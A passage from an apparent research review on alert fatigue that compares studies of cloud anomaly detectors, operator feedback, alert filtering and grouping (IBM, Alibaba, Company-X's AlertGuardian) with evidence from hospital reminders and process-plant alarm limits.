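Ganatra and colleagues come close to measuring alert fatigue. They count the incidents that engineers never investigated. Most services had a low share of these, but a considerable number had a high one. In a few services, more than half of the monitors were "non-actionable", meaning that engineers investigated fewer than 10% of their incidents. But the researchers define an uninvestigated incident as a false alarm, so a real fault that a worn-out engineer ignored would be counted as one too, and the figures cannot show how often fatigue was the cause.

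*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft services that run large language models with the company's other services from June 2020 to February 2024. It relies on what engineers wrote in the incident records.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
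| False alarms among monitors' incidents | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Moving an alert threshold usually reduces either missed faults or false alarms and increases the other. The generative AI services did worse on both, so their monitors must have had weaknesses other than their thresholds. Chen and colleagues point out that almost half of these services were still in development or preview and that many of their monitors were adapted from older ones. Some failures also leave no error to detect. A model may return a poor answer while every technical measurement looks normal, so a user is the first to notice.

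The Microsoft false-alarm rates of 4% to 11% are not directly comparable with the 1,000-series example, where more than 99% of the detector's alerts were false. The Microsoft rates cover incidents, after teams have chosen their thresholds, and count only those that someone recorded as false. They exclude incidents that resolved themselves, as 19.7% of the serious generative AI incidents did. Many alerts can therefore need no action even where the recorded false-alarm rate is low.

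To test whether engineers respond less as alert volume rises, researchers would need to know who received each alert, how many others that person had recently received, and whether and how quickly they responded. Huawei's data included processing times and Microsoft's included whether anyone investigated, but neither study related these to the number of alerts a person had received. Hospital software makes that comparison easier because it stores the clinician's response to every reminder.

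### How clinicians respond to more reminders

Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records on 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination or a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per patient visit and accepted 19% of them.

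The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). It was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. For the middle half of clinicians, repeats made up between 16.5% and 35.1% of reminders. The model implies that acceptance drops by about a third over that range.

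A constant ratio of 0.70 gives the same kind of curve as the invented example of an engineer who responds to each alert with probability exp(−*n*/*k*). Here *n* is the number of reminders per visit, and

*k* = −1 / ln 0.70 ≈ 2.8

On this curve, the number of reminders a clinician accepts per visit is proportional to *n* × exp(−*n*/*k*), which is highest when *n* equals *k*. The typical clinician, with 3.2 reminders per visit, was slightly past that point. One more reminder per visit would reduce the number accepted by about 8%, since 0.70 × 4.2/3.2 ≈ 0.92. Given the confidence interval, the peak could be anywhere between two and five reminders. But the researchers chose the shape of the curve in advance, so the result can't confirm that the acceptance rate falls exponentially.

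Limited time is a simpler explanation and fits almost as well. If clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 reminders would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, even with no loss of attention or trust. That decrease is within the confidence interval.

The study also compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician on busy and quiet days, so those who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. The model adjusted for how many other illnesses the patients had, but the records did not show how rushed the clinicians were. The total number of patients or visits made no difference to acceptance, which is evidence against general tiredness as the cause. Contrary to the fatigue explanation, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured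 factor explains this, such as having patients who take many medicines.

When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Overriding a repeat may be sensible, since a good reason for declining the first reminder may still apply months later. Nobody reviewed whether the overrides in this study were correct.

Other hospital studies that Ancker and colleagues cite disagree about the effect of alert volume. An influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of drug alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. In another study, reviewers examined individual overrides and found that inappropriate ones were associated with the number of noncritical alerts arriving at the same time. The second finding is stronger evidence of harm because the alerts that were inappropriately overridden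 deserved a response.

The evidence against desensitization in the New York study comes from only six new reminders. Acceptance of one of them, for flu vaccination, fell after an early peak, probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere. In an earlier study of alerts that prompted doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

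Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate even if people respond to the remaining alerts as they did before. After one hospital removed such alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Out of 100 alerts, the pharmacists originally accepted seven. If the hospital had removed 50 that they always overrode, the same seven would be 14% of the remaining 50, and the override rate would be 86%. To show that the pharmacists had become more attentive, the hospital would have to compare their responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the removal.

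*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that examined alerts in bedside monitoring. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and four a mixture. The counts do not measure how much slower or less often nurses respond for each additional alarm.

The timing of alerts may matter as much as their number. Clinicians told Newton and colleagues that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. The reminders in the New York study usually appeared at that moment. Some of Newton and colleagues' interviewees also felt little fatigue from alerts they had stopped relying on. Cloud engineers who don't complain about a detector may therefore be satisfied with it or have stopped relying on it.

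### Alarm limits in process plants

Operators in the control rooms of refineries, chemical plants and power stations had too many alarms long before cloud engineers did, and their industries set numerical limits. The main documents are ISA-18.2, a US standard, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. As Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, recounts, EEMUA 191 grew out of a 1997 report for the British safety regulator. The guide is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), but the figures below come from earlier ones. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, combines the limits in one table, which includes these:

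| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator in ten minutes, normal operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on an estimate of working time. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess the situation, correct it and see the measurement return towards normal. The estimate assumes that every alarm deserves this work and doesn't cover how many false alarms an operator will tolerate before losing trust.

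The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, with daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks reached 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. Atkinson gives a lower industry average of two to four alarms per ten minutes, which is still above EEMUA's recommendation.

The Energy Institute also describes the explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998, which killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms. The plant normally had 300 to 400 alarms a day, or between two and three every ten minutes. This is well below the industry averages in the same document, so a daily count would not have singled the plant out. During one incident there were 8,500 alarms, about 12 a minute. Operators could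 not have managed that many, but they had formed the habit of ignoring alarms at a far lower rate.

### What happened when plants removed alarms

At a petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, operators received an average of one alarm a minute. Nine alarms caused 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company reviewed its alarms, removed 25% of them and changed another 15%. The average rate fell by 26%, and the number of alarms that were permanently on dropped from 30 to eight.

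The rate was still more than seven alarms per ten minutes, far above the target of one. Stopping only the nine worst alarms would have reduced it to about 1.5, because they caused so much of the activity. The company may have had good reasons to keep some of them, but the comparison shows that the number of rules a team deletes is a poor measure of progress. In a student dissertation, Snelgar started from the worst alarms at one site and identified improvements that could reduce its alarm rate by a projected 40%.

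Both figures describe the number of alarms, not whether operators noticed more real problems afterwards. Safety engineers often have to assume an answer to that question. Atkinson reports that risk calculations are commonly based on operators failing to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, without any real justification for the number.

People may not agree on which alarms to remove. Atkinson had qualified operators at a British plant work through the same alarms in a realistic simulator and rate each one with a questionnaire that EEMUA recommends. The choices were "action", "check", "noted", "little use" and "nuisance". In one exercise, 13 operators rated 28 alarms. All 13 chose "action" for one alarm. For another, five chose "action", three "check", two "noted", two "little use" and one "nuisance".

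Agreement in that exercise was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a second exercise, with six operators and 23 alarms, it was 0.20. Even tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.67. Agreement was this low even though the operators had similar training and saw the same alarms in the same order, so a cloud team should be cautious about deleting a rule because one engineer called its alerts a nuisance.

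### How far these findings apply to clouds

Cloud teams can't simply copy the limit of one alarm every ten minutes. If each alert took ten minutes to handle, Huawei's 200 alerts an hour would occupy 33 people, and a single Company-X system with 200 alerts a minute would occupy 2,000. Cloud engineers evidently deal with most alerts in much less time, or not at all. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust its figures. The method behind the limit is more useful than the number. A team can measure how long its own alerts take to handle and compare the total with its engineers' available hours. Google's limit of two incidents per shift is based on the same reasoning.

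The advice to start with the noisiest alarms also applies to clouds, where a few rules often cause much of the alert volume. It works less well when one fault makes hundreds of services send alerts. Each rule may fire only once or twice, so fixing any one rule would not prevent the alert storm.

The hospital results are better evidence that acceptance falls as alerts increase than of how far it would fall in cloud operations. A repeat in the New York study was a second reminder about one patient within a year, while a Huawei engineer might see the same warning many times in a morning. Extended to 20 reminders per visit, the curve gives the implausible prediction that clinicians would accept them at about 0.2% of their usual rate. People would probably change how they work before then, for instance by sorting alerts or asking someone to turn them off.

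The consequences of ignoring an alert also vary more widely in clouds. A clinician who skips a vaccination reminder can often make up for it at the next visit, while an operator who ignores a plant alarm may have only minutes to prevent an explosion. A cloud alert may concern one spare machine or a database that millions of people depend on. An engineer who responds to only 10% of alerts might be choosing well or badly which ones to ignore, so a study of cloud logs would need to measure responses to serious alerts separately.

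Muting also makes alert logs harder to interpret. A plant operator can "shelve" an alarm, hiding it temporarily and often with a time limit, and the guidance calls for formal approval of lasting changes. At Huawei, engineers can block alerts with their own rules, and Yang and colleagues describe deciding when those rules should expire as a crucial problem. If a log omits blocked alerts, a team that mutes its noisiest rule will appear to respond to a larger share of its alerts, just as the pharmacists' override rate could fall without any change in attention. Any real fault behind the muted alerts would go unanswered, but the log would not show a dismissal. To measure fatigue in a cloud team, researchers would therefore have to count both the alerts engineers received and those they muted.

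## Case reports of cloud detectors that collect operators' verdicts

Alert logs may record what engineers did about an alert, but rarely what they thought of it. A few organisations have asked engineers for their opinion when an alert arrives. The fullest published account from a cloud operator is about the IBM Cloud Console, the website through which customers use IBM's cloud services.

### The detector at the IBM Cloud Console

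The Console consists of nearly 100 microservices, small programs that each do one job. When Islam and colleagues described it in 2020, IBM ran each one in ten data centres. The Console depends on almost every other part of IBM Cloud, so a fault elsewhere can affect the Console's response times. This makes the Console useful for monitoring the whole platform, but some of its alerts concern faults that the Console team can't repair.

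The team's existing monitor used statistics and fixed limits. It sent so many alerts, many of them false, that the team couldn't rely on them, and it missed real deviations on several occasions. IBM's developers help operate the software they write, so the time they spent on alerts left less time for new features.

The replacement is the autoencoder from the example of the service that slows down at two in the morning. Every five minutes, it scores the latest interval and makes a small update to its model. Every six hours, a separate job retrains the model on about a month of recent data. IBM needs the retraining because it keeps adding services, and the model has no input for a measurement that was absent from its training data. Until the next retraining, the detector leaves out the new measurement and sends a warning about it. Most of these warnings are harmless, but a server error that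 has not occurred before may point to a bug in new code, so the software ranks the warnings by error code.

Frequent retraining can reduce false alerts without engineers' help. Once a harmless change has been in the training data for a while, the model may stop flagging it. But the model may also come to treat lasting faults as normal. To prevent this, Islam and colleagues suggested in 2024 leaving known anomalies, and a margin of time around them, out of the training data, although someone has to identify the anomalies first.

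### Four answers in a chat message

Each alert in the team's Slack channel includes a summary, a link to graphs, and the number of unusual measurements in each group of components. If an alert comes within ten minutes of the previous one, the software puts it in the same thread, so a half-hour disturbance that trips every test can appear as one thread instead of six separate messages.

The graphs let an engineer compare the odd hour with the ones before it. In one published example, data from one programming interface stopped arriving for a while, which had not happened before. Requests to a second interface, which normally came in single bursts, arrived continuously. Neither pattern has to be a fault, and only the team can find out. The message therefore offers four answers:

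- an anomaly that affects a client
- an anomaly without impact
- not an anomaly
- not sure

The team can answer more than once. A database keeps every click, but the message shows only the latest answer and who gave it. An engineer who disagrees has to overrule a named colleague in front of the team, which may make disagreement look rarer than it is. IBM could use the stored clicks to count how often engineers contradicted each other, but Islam and colleagues published no count.

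The IBM paper says that operators' answers improve the models but does not explain how. An autoencoder learns from ordinary data and cannot directly use an example labelled "anomaly". IBM could have used the answers to remove confirmed faults from the training data, to move the threshold, or to choose between versions of the model.

### What IBM reported after a year

Islam and colleagues reported that, after a year in production, their detector had given warnings up to 20 minutes earlier than the previous tools and raised far fewer false alarms. They point out that 20 minutes is a long time for a service that promises 99.999% availability, which allows only about five minutes of downtime a year.

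However, "up to 20 minutes" is the largest lead, as the operations team reported it to the researchers, and the typical lead could have been much shorter. The report gives no false-alarm rate for either the old or the new system. For the Console's own data, the researchers relied on what they call anecdotal feedback, because no standard benchmark existed for data with so many measurements.

The report also omits how many alerts the detector sent and how many of them engineers answered. Suppose the detector sent 600 alerts in the year, and engineers answered 60 and called 45 of those real anomalies. Precision would be 75% among the answered alerts, but across all 600 it could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the 540 unanswered alerts were real, to 97.5%, if all of them were.

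Even complete counts wouldn't show what the buttons contributed, because IBM introduced them together with a new model, a new threshold and regular retraining, any of which could have reduced false alarms. To isolate the effect of the answers, IBM would have had to run one model that learned from them alongside another that didn't, as Gronewald and colleagues did with accounting entries.

Some evidence suggests that few engineers answered. Islam and colleagues remark that practitioners have no time for detailed labelling and are sometimes unaware that there was a problem, and they give this as a reason to prefer models that need no labels. In other words, the people who built the buttons did not want the detector to depend on the buttons. This remark is more persuasive than the claim about false alarms, because it would have suited the builders better to report that engineers used the buttons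 all the time.

The same reasoning applies to most reports that people write about their own systems. Two of the six authors worked at IBM and the other four at a Canadian university. Together they designed, ran and evaluated the detector. Their account is good evidence that such a system can run in production for a year, and a good source on mistakes that outsiders would never hear about. For example, the researchers first tested the detector on IBM's staging environment, where developers try out software before release, and found that its traffic was too unlike real traffic to be useful.

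A case report by a detector's builders is limited evidence that the detector helped, because the builders choose what to measure, what to compare it with and when to publish. Teams also seldom publish papers about detectors they soon switch off, so the published cases probably include too many successes.

### Ten alerts about one database server

Islam and colleagues did publish counts for one smaller test. They ran the detector on processor, memory and file-system readings taken every ten seconds from one virtual machine that hosted a database. The detector flagged ten periods in a month of data (265,200 readings), and the operations team then judged whether each period was really unusual. Of the 419 readings in the flagged periods, 309 were in periods the team confirmed, a precision of 74%.

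Engineers, though, receive alerts rather than readings. Given the published lengths of the ten periods, the 110 wrong readings must have come from either one long period or one of two possible sets of four shorter periods. If each period had raised one alert, either nine or six of the ten alerts would have been right.

Both figures are far above the 0.6% in the 1,000-series example, but the team was confirming that something was unusual, which is easier than confirming a fault that needs repair. The reported recall of 100% is even less reliable, because it means only that the team knew of no anomaly the detector had missed, and people can easily overlook one among 264,781 unflagged readings. The number of alerts would also be a problem on a larger scale, since ten a month from one server is about 325 a day from 1,000 such servers.

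### Where the 2024 labels came from

IBM changed the platform considerably after 2021, and the characteristics of its data changed too. Islam and colleagues collected data from the new system from January 22 to June 7, 2024, and published it with 25 confirmed anomalies so that other researchers could test detectors on it. They took the anomalies from three sources. The last column of the table shows how many of these anomalies the better of their two detectors found in the three months they used for testing.

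| Source | Anomalies | Found in the test period |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker, for events that affected customers | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Log of failures in automated tests | 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Operations team's chat messages, after confirmation | 11 | 5 of 9 |

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers used tickets, test logs and ordinary conversation, but not the answers from the four buttons. The buttons may have collected too few answers to be useful, or the 2020 detector may no longer have been running by then. The paper doesn't make the reason clear. It recommends human feedback as a way to reduce false positives in future and cites the 2020 system as an example.

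Labels taken from conversations have imprecise times. The researchers set the start of each anomaly 20 minutes before someone reported it, to allow for the time staff took to notice the problem, make their first checks and write the message. A detector that fires during those 20 minutes is credited with early detection even if the fault had not begun.

The team had 25 anomalies in four and a half months, about one every five and a half days. Only three of them affected customers, or one every six and a half weeks. In some of the other cases, the team had redirected traffic to healthy copies of the Console, and the fault then continued for hours without users noticing much, though the team still had to find and repair the cause.

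The second of IBM's four answers, "Anomaly but no impact", is too broad. It fits a fault that still needs repair but has been hidden by redirecting traffic, and it also fits a planned restart that needs no follow-up. If a filter learned from that answer to withhold both kinds of alert, the team would not be warned that it was running on spare capacity. A separate answer for "no impact yet, but needs repair" would avoid this but add a fifth button.

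Islam and colleagues call it an open problem to tell automatically which anomalies affect customers and which the platform handles by itself. They add that sorting alerts outside working hours can be exhausting, so even a rough solution would help.

### Catching more anomalies with more alerts

*ClouDens*, which shares two authors with the earlier IBM papers, tested a newer detector on the same three months of data. The detector splits the measurements into eight groups by type of error and by summary statistic, such as the count or the average response time. Each group has its own model, which also uses information about which services share a component or a data centre. The detector sends an alert if any of the chosen models flags an interval.

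The table compares three combinations with the better detector from 2024. An alert here means one flagged five-minute interval. Slack threads cover ten minutes, so there would be somewhat fewer threads than alerts.

| Detector | Alerts a day | Outside confirmed anomalies | Anomalies found, of 19 | Affecting customers, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 detector | 0.9 | 71 of 79 | 6 | 1 |
| *ClouDens*, two groups | 2.0 | 153 of 185 | 10 | 2 |
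| *ClouDens*, four groups | 2.8 | 225 of 256 | 10 | 3 |
| *ClouDens*, all eight groups | 5.0 | 402 of 458 | 13 | 3 |

Using all eight groups instead of two finds three more anomalies and adds 273 alerts, or 91 for each extra anomaly. In every row, 83% to 90% of the alerts fall outside the confirmed anomalies. Five alerts a day is not many for a team to read, but if engineers stop responding because of low precision rather than high volume, they could come to ignore all four detectors.

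The true share of useless alerts is probably somewhat lower, because some flagged intervals may have been real events that the platform handled by itself, like the burst of server errors in April that matched no known incident. Operators could have settled this with one click per alert, but none of them judged these alerts.

The *ClouDens* figures in this table have a more serious problem. The scoring method flags a fixed share of the highest scores in the whole test period. For the count of server errors, the share is 0.2%, which made 53 of the 26,488 intervals alerts. A live detector can't do this, because in March it doesn't yet have the scores for May. Fixing the share also fixes the number of alerts in advance, regardless of how many problems the platform has.

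*Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, by two of the same researchers, applied a stricter rule, setting each threshold using only the earlier part of the data and then keeping it fixed. The scoring scale gives 0 to a detector that never sends an alert and 100 to a perfect one. None of the five models scored above 0 on the IBM data. In two of the three versions of the data, all five missed every anomaly. In the third, three models scored between −10 and −14 because of their false alerts, and the other two scored 0.

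By this measure, a team that had installed any of these models with a fixed threshold would have done at least as well with no detector. The researchers mostly blame the outdated thresholds rather than the models. IBM's own practice in 2020 was less exposed to this problem because it retrained every six hours. Still, the result suggests that someone has to keep adjusting the threshold, which requires a steady supply of recent verdicts, and these are what busy engineers seem least able to give.

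### A ticketing company where software made the labels

Hrusto (2024), in *Enhancing DevOps with Autonomous Monitors*, worked with two Swedish companies that had trouble with their alerts. The first sells public transport tickets and ran 20 services in Microsoft's cloud. Many of its alerts arrived in one Slack channel, all with the same priority and not addressed to anyone. Developers replied in the channel that they would look now or later, and some looked only at alerts about services they knew.

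The developers called the alerts that came back every day "normal alerts" and ignored them unless there were unusually many. They once missed more than 20,000 failed requests while busy with other notifications. Their replies in the channel were a kind of verdict, but nobody recorded them in a form that software could learn from.

Hrusto's first remedy was a "smart filter" that learned when to send an alert. The company had no labelled examples to train it on, so software produced them. The software set a limit for each of 88 measurements that only unusually high values would cross. It then labelled a five-minute interval "send" if more than eight measurements exceeded their limits, or if any measurement from one of the most vulnerable services did. Developers had identified those services, and this was the only part of the labels that came from people. The researchers chose limits that would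 give about 13 alerts a day, a third of the existing number, but acknowledged that nobody knows the best number.

On a week of test data, the filter would have sent 108 alerts, compared with 211 from the existing rules. It also flagged a ticket machine failure that the existing rules had missed, 30 minutes before customers reported it. This detection is better evidence for the filter than the drop in volume, because any filter can halve the number of alerts.

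The filter also scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of precision and recall. But software had also produced the labels in that test, so a high score means the filter had learned the labelling rule, and the developers might have disagreed with many of its decisions. The filter was a prototype, and collecting developers' feedback on live alerts was left for later work, so this case can't show whether a team would keep using it.

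Hrusto later replaced generated labels, partly because they were untrustworthy, with deep-learning detectors that need no labels. Hrusto called this design autonomous monitors and also introduced it at the second company, which makes software for managing product information. The monitors' alerts show the measurement's current value and threshold, along with a possible cause that GPT-3.5, a language model, generates from the service's logs.

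The thesis concludes that the monitors work in practice. It also records that Hrusto led their design, implementation and evaluation, and was the only researcher in the discussions with the second company's staff. People are often polite to a tool's builder, so an outside evaluator might have heard more complaints.

### When experts can't explain a flag

Kim, Locke and colleagues encountered people who agreed too readily, whereas the worry at IBM was that engineers would not answer. Their paper, *Decoding Anomalies! Unraveling Operational Challenges in Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Validation*, draws on 12 months with ERA Environmental Management Solutions and interviews with eight people, including project managers, software managers and environmental scientists. ERA is a Montreal company whose software helps manufacturers track their chemical use and comply with regulations. Customers enter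 thousands of values a day. ERA's analysts check them, and a learned detector now suggests which ones look wrong.

One of its examples shows that a verdict can depend heavily on how a tool adds up the data. A customer records the value 1.5 on three consecutive days, then only once a week.

| How the tool groups the entries | Values the detector sees | What looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By week | 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 | The first week is too high |
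| Spread over days | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.3, 0.3 | The later days are too low |
| As entered | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | Nothing |

One expert took the last view and said the value should be 1.5 whenever anyone records it. An expert who rejects either of the first two flags is rejecting the grouping, so raising the threshold would be the wrong response. Cloud teams face the same choice when they decide whether to average over five minutes or an hour.

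ERA's experts also disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Some preferred a summary, which they thought was easier for newcomers, and others wanted the daily values to look for causes. The researchers eventually showed monthly, weekly and daily figures side by side, and both groups accepted this.

Flags without an obvious cause were harder to judge. When the experts asked why the model had flagged a value, the researchers could give only statistical reasons, such as the value being rare. Kim and colleagues found that people in this position tend to accept the model's judgement. The model then learns from labels that people gave only because it suggested them, so its measured precision would rise even if its flags were no better.

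They don't report how often this happened, or how many flags the experts accepted and rejected, so the failure could be common or limited to a few memorable cases. It is also unclear whether ERA kept the detector after the study. But cloud teams could plausibly have the same problem, especially now that some alerts come with a confidently worded explanation. IBM's "not sure" button is an easy partial remedy, because an engineer who can't explain an anomaly doesn't have to agree with it.

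When ERA's experts could explain a flag, the team changed the detector so that the same circumstances would not raise it again. Kim and colleagues also propose storing past anomalies with their explanations and showing similar ones next to each new flag. Experts could then compare the flag with past cases as well as with the model's explanation.

### One report a day at EDF

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes TAMIS, a system that checks the French electricity producer EDF's daily forecasts of how its power plants and reservoirs will operate the next day. Each forecast has 48 half-hourly values, and TAMIS compares it with about three years of history. It ranks the results and emails experts a short report containing only the most abnormal cases. The experts accept or reject these, and EDF uses their verdicts to retrain the model.

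Before TAMIS, the experts complained mainly about the number of alarms. Afterwards, they said that the daily report helped them decide faster what to look at first, and the paper concludes that alert fatigue fell significantly. It doesn't give the number of alarms before or after, the number of experts or the number of verdicts, and it doesn't test how much the daily verdicts improve the model. TAMIS was in operation when the paper came out, but the paper doesn't report how long it had been running or how many experts still opened the email.

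EDF did not need those verdicts to get started. In separate labelling campaigns, people examined 6,931 daily profiles and found 376 anomalies (5.4%). For a new power plant, which has no labels, EDF starts with a general model and adapts it as experts give their answers. This order makes sense because busy staff may lose patience if they have to label the first few hundred examples before the detector is any good.

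The 5.4% share of anomalies is probably too high for ordinary days. EDF's three datasets cover 9,453 series, so at that rate more than 500 would be abnormal every day, far too many for a short report. Vautier and colleagues warn that their labelled anomalies may not match the real frequency. If anomalies are rarer in practice, the daily report has lower precision than the tests suggest, for the same reason that most alerts about rare faults are false.

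TAMIS evaluates each day using 20 fairly simple properties, such as the highest value, the largest jump between half-hours and the number of missing values. According to the paper, these properties gave the operational teams a quick indication of the physical cause, and choosing them was critical for adoption. ERA's experts had also wanted a quick indication of the cause but mostly didn't get one.

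The verdicts are still one-sided, like all operator feedback, because the experts never see forecasts that rank too low for the report. A cloud team can't wait until the next morning to hear about an outage, but many anomalies are not outages, and those could go into a daily list for someone with half an hour set aside to judge them. IBM instead asked engineers for their verdicts at times when they might have been busy keeping the Console running.

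## Before-and-after measurements of filtering, grouping and summarising alerts

The IBM detector sent people chat messages at any hour, while the EDF detector sent a daily email. A team can change how alerts are delivered, or filter them before they reach engineers, without changing the detector itself. Several large companies have published measurements from before and after such a change. Alerts are easy to count, so these figures are good evidence that alert volume fell. They are weaker evidence that engineers found more real problems or repaired them faster, because other things changed in the meantime.

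### Page, ticket or daily digest

A page gets the fastest response, but it interrupts an engineer even when the alert is false. A ticket lets engineers finish what they are doing, and a daily digest replaces many interruptions with one. With either, a fault can go unnoticed until the damage has spread. If anomalies occur evenly through the day, a digest sent every 24 hours delays them by 12 hours on average, so the team has to separate urgent alerts from the rest before anyone has looked at them. Burn-rate rules identify urgent alerts by measuring harm to users, which a learned anomaly score does not do.

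### One message per alert or per group

*SkyNet* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure at Alibaba Cloud in which half of the cables connecting a data centre to the internet broke at once. Monitoring tools sent more than 10,000 alerts within minutes. The operators saw that several devices were losing data and isolated them, which didn't help. They then suspected damaged cables, but the losses came from congestion on the cables that still worked. One tool had sent a congestion alert at the start, but nobody noticed it among the others. Recovery took several hours.

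Alibaba's operators can quickly diagnose a fault from up to about 20 alerts. SkyNet, the system the company built after this failure, therefore groups alerts by time and by location in the network. It lists the types of alert in each group and ranks the groups using data on affected traffic and customers. The aim is to show operators about ten messages instead of 10,000.

Yang and colleagues at Alibaba report in their introduction that the average time to mitigate severe failures fell by 80%. In their abstract, they instead report that SkyNet shortened the time for over 80% of failures. Severe failures happen only a few times a year, so an average over the system's 18 months in operation probably covers few of them.

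Grouping by time and location can merge two unrelated faults that happen together. According to *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems*, grouping alerts with similar wording ignores cause and effect, so it could separate Huawei's full-disk alert from the database alerts that followed. According to the same paper, grouping by statistics works poorly for rare alerts, which have too little history.

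Grouping alerts can also hide differences between them. Bharadwaj and Tu (2026), in *Agentic Observability*, describe an alert at Adobe about malformed web content, which repeats every minute until someone corrects the content. The messages look like duplicates, but each may concern a different piece of content with a different error. An engineer who fixed the first error and closed the group could leave the others unfixed.

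### Ranking by severity

Ranking removes no alerts, but people miss those ranked below the point where they stop reading. The simplest method ranks alerts by the severity label on each rule, which can put the consequences of a fault above its cause, as in Huawei's disk failure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites several studies that found severity alone inadequate. Better rankings also use the importance of the affected machine and its past behaviour, so they are of little help to a team without an up-to-date inventory of its machines.

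A learned ranking can miss more attacks than a simple one. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 47,064 groups of security alerts in which reviewers could see about a quarter of the groups. Ranking by alert counts alone kept 42.4% of the 1,621 groups linked to an attack, while a learned model that used the alerts' signatures and rough counts kept 6.0%. A random selection of the same size would have kept about 26%, so the model systematically ranked attacks too low.

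### A chart, a cause or a written summary

An engineer given a chart has to interpret it and then search for the cause. Naming a probable cause saves that search if the cause is right, but if it is wrong, the engineer starts in the wrong place and may not consider the alternatives. A written summary can cover a dozen alerts in a paragraph, but the software selects which details to omit.

The order of the details also matters. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an AI agent whose Slack messages open with the severity, a plain explanation and the probable cause, followed by the evidence and a confidence label. A collapsed block at the end lists the documents consulted and the number of data queries that failed. Someone who reads only the top of the message could therefore accept the cause without learning that, for example, half of the queries had failed. Showing the number of failed queries next to the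 cause would add one line to the message.

### How AlertGuardian works

AlertGuardian filters and summarises alerts, and proposes changes to the rules that generate noisy ones. Yu and colleagues developed it for Company-X, where most systems sent at least 200 alerts a minute.

The filter divides the stream of alerts into one-minute windows and adds an artificial alert to every window. A real alert that nearly always appears alongside the artificial one is firing nearly all the time, so it probably provides little information about the state of the system. The share of windows in which both appear is *k*/*c*, where *k* is the number of windows containing both and *c* is the total number of windows. In an invented example, an alert with a badly set processor limit might fire in 1,200 of a day's 1,440 minutes, a share of 0.83. An alert that fires only during a 30-minute nightly restart would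 have a share of 0.02.

The filter does not use this share directly. It trains a graph model, a network in which each alert is a point and the links record how often two alerts fire in the same minute. The model also compares the alerts' contents, such as the rule and the service they name. Before training, the software replaces the identifiers of individual components with a placeholder, so that 500 alerts about 500 components count as one kind of alert. The filter then withholds every alert whose similarity to the artificial one is at least 0.7. (Anyone rebuilding the filter should check the published formula, which gives identical alerts a score of 0, although the text describes 1 as most similar.)

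Company-X chose a small model for this step because a language model would have been too slow and expensive. The filter processes a minute's alerts in under 200 milliseconds. Alibaba also decided against language models for its first stage because one of its monitoring tools alone produces about 10 million log entries every 15 minutes.

The method's weak point is its assumption that constant alerts are harmless. Adobe's content alert repeats every minute while the fault remains unfixed, so if the fault lasted for days, the filter could classify the alert as noise. The filter could also miss nightly alerts that are noise. They rarely coincide with the artificial alert, so it presumably catches them only if they resemble other noisy alerts.

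A language model, DeepSeek V3, handles the remaining alerts. For each one, software looks up related company documents, such as explanations of the rule and tickets from past incidents. The model then decides whether anyone needs to act. If not, the system sends nothing. Otherwise, the model writes one report with up to five alerts, a probable cause, an explanation, a remedy and links to the documents.

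On data from a gaming platform, the model's decision whether to act matched the incident reports in 98.5% of cases, and the model identified the right cause in 90.5%. Without the company documents, the figures were 86.5% and 82.5%. The 98.5% figure does not separate needless reports from incidents the model wrongly left unreported, and the engineer on duty can see only the needless reports.

### Which rule changes engineers accepted

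Every 30 minutes, a group of language-model agents examines the rules that produced the most recent noise. One agent looks for patterns, another retrieves documents, a third rewrites the rule and a fourth tests the new version on past alerts. The new rule must have valid syntax, keep every alert known to be critical, and reduce noise to below 5% of the rule's alerts. If it fails, the agents try again, up to 30 times. If no version passes, they leave the rule unchanged. Engineers decide on the proposals that pass. The table totals their decisions for four of the company's systems.

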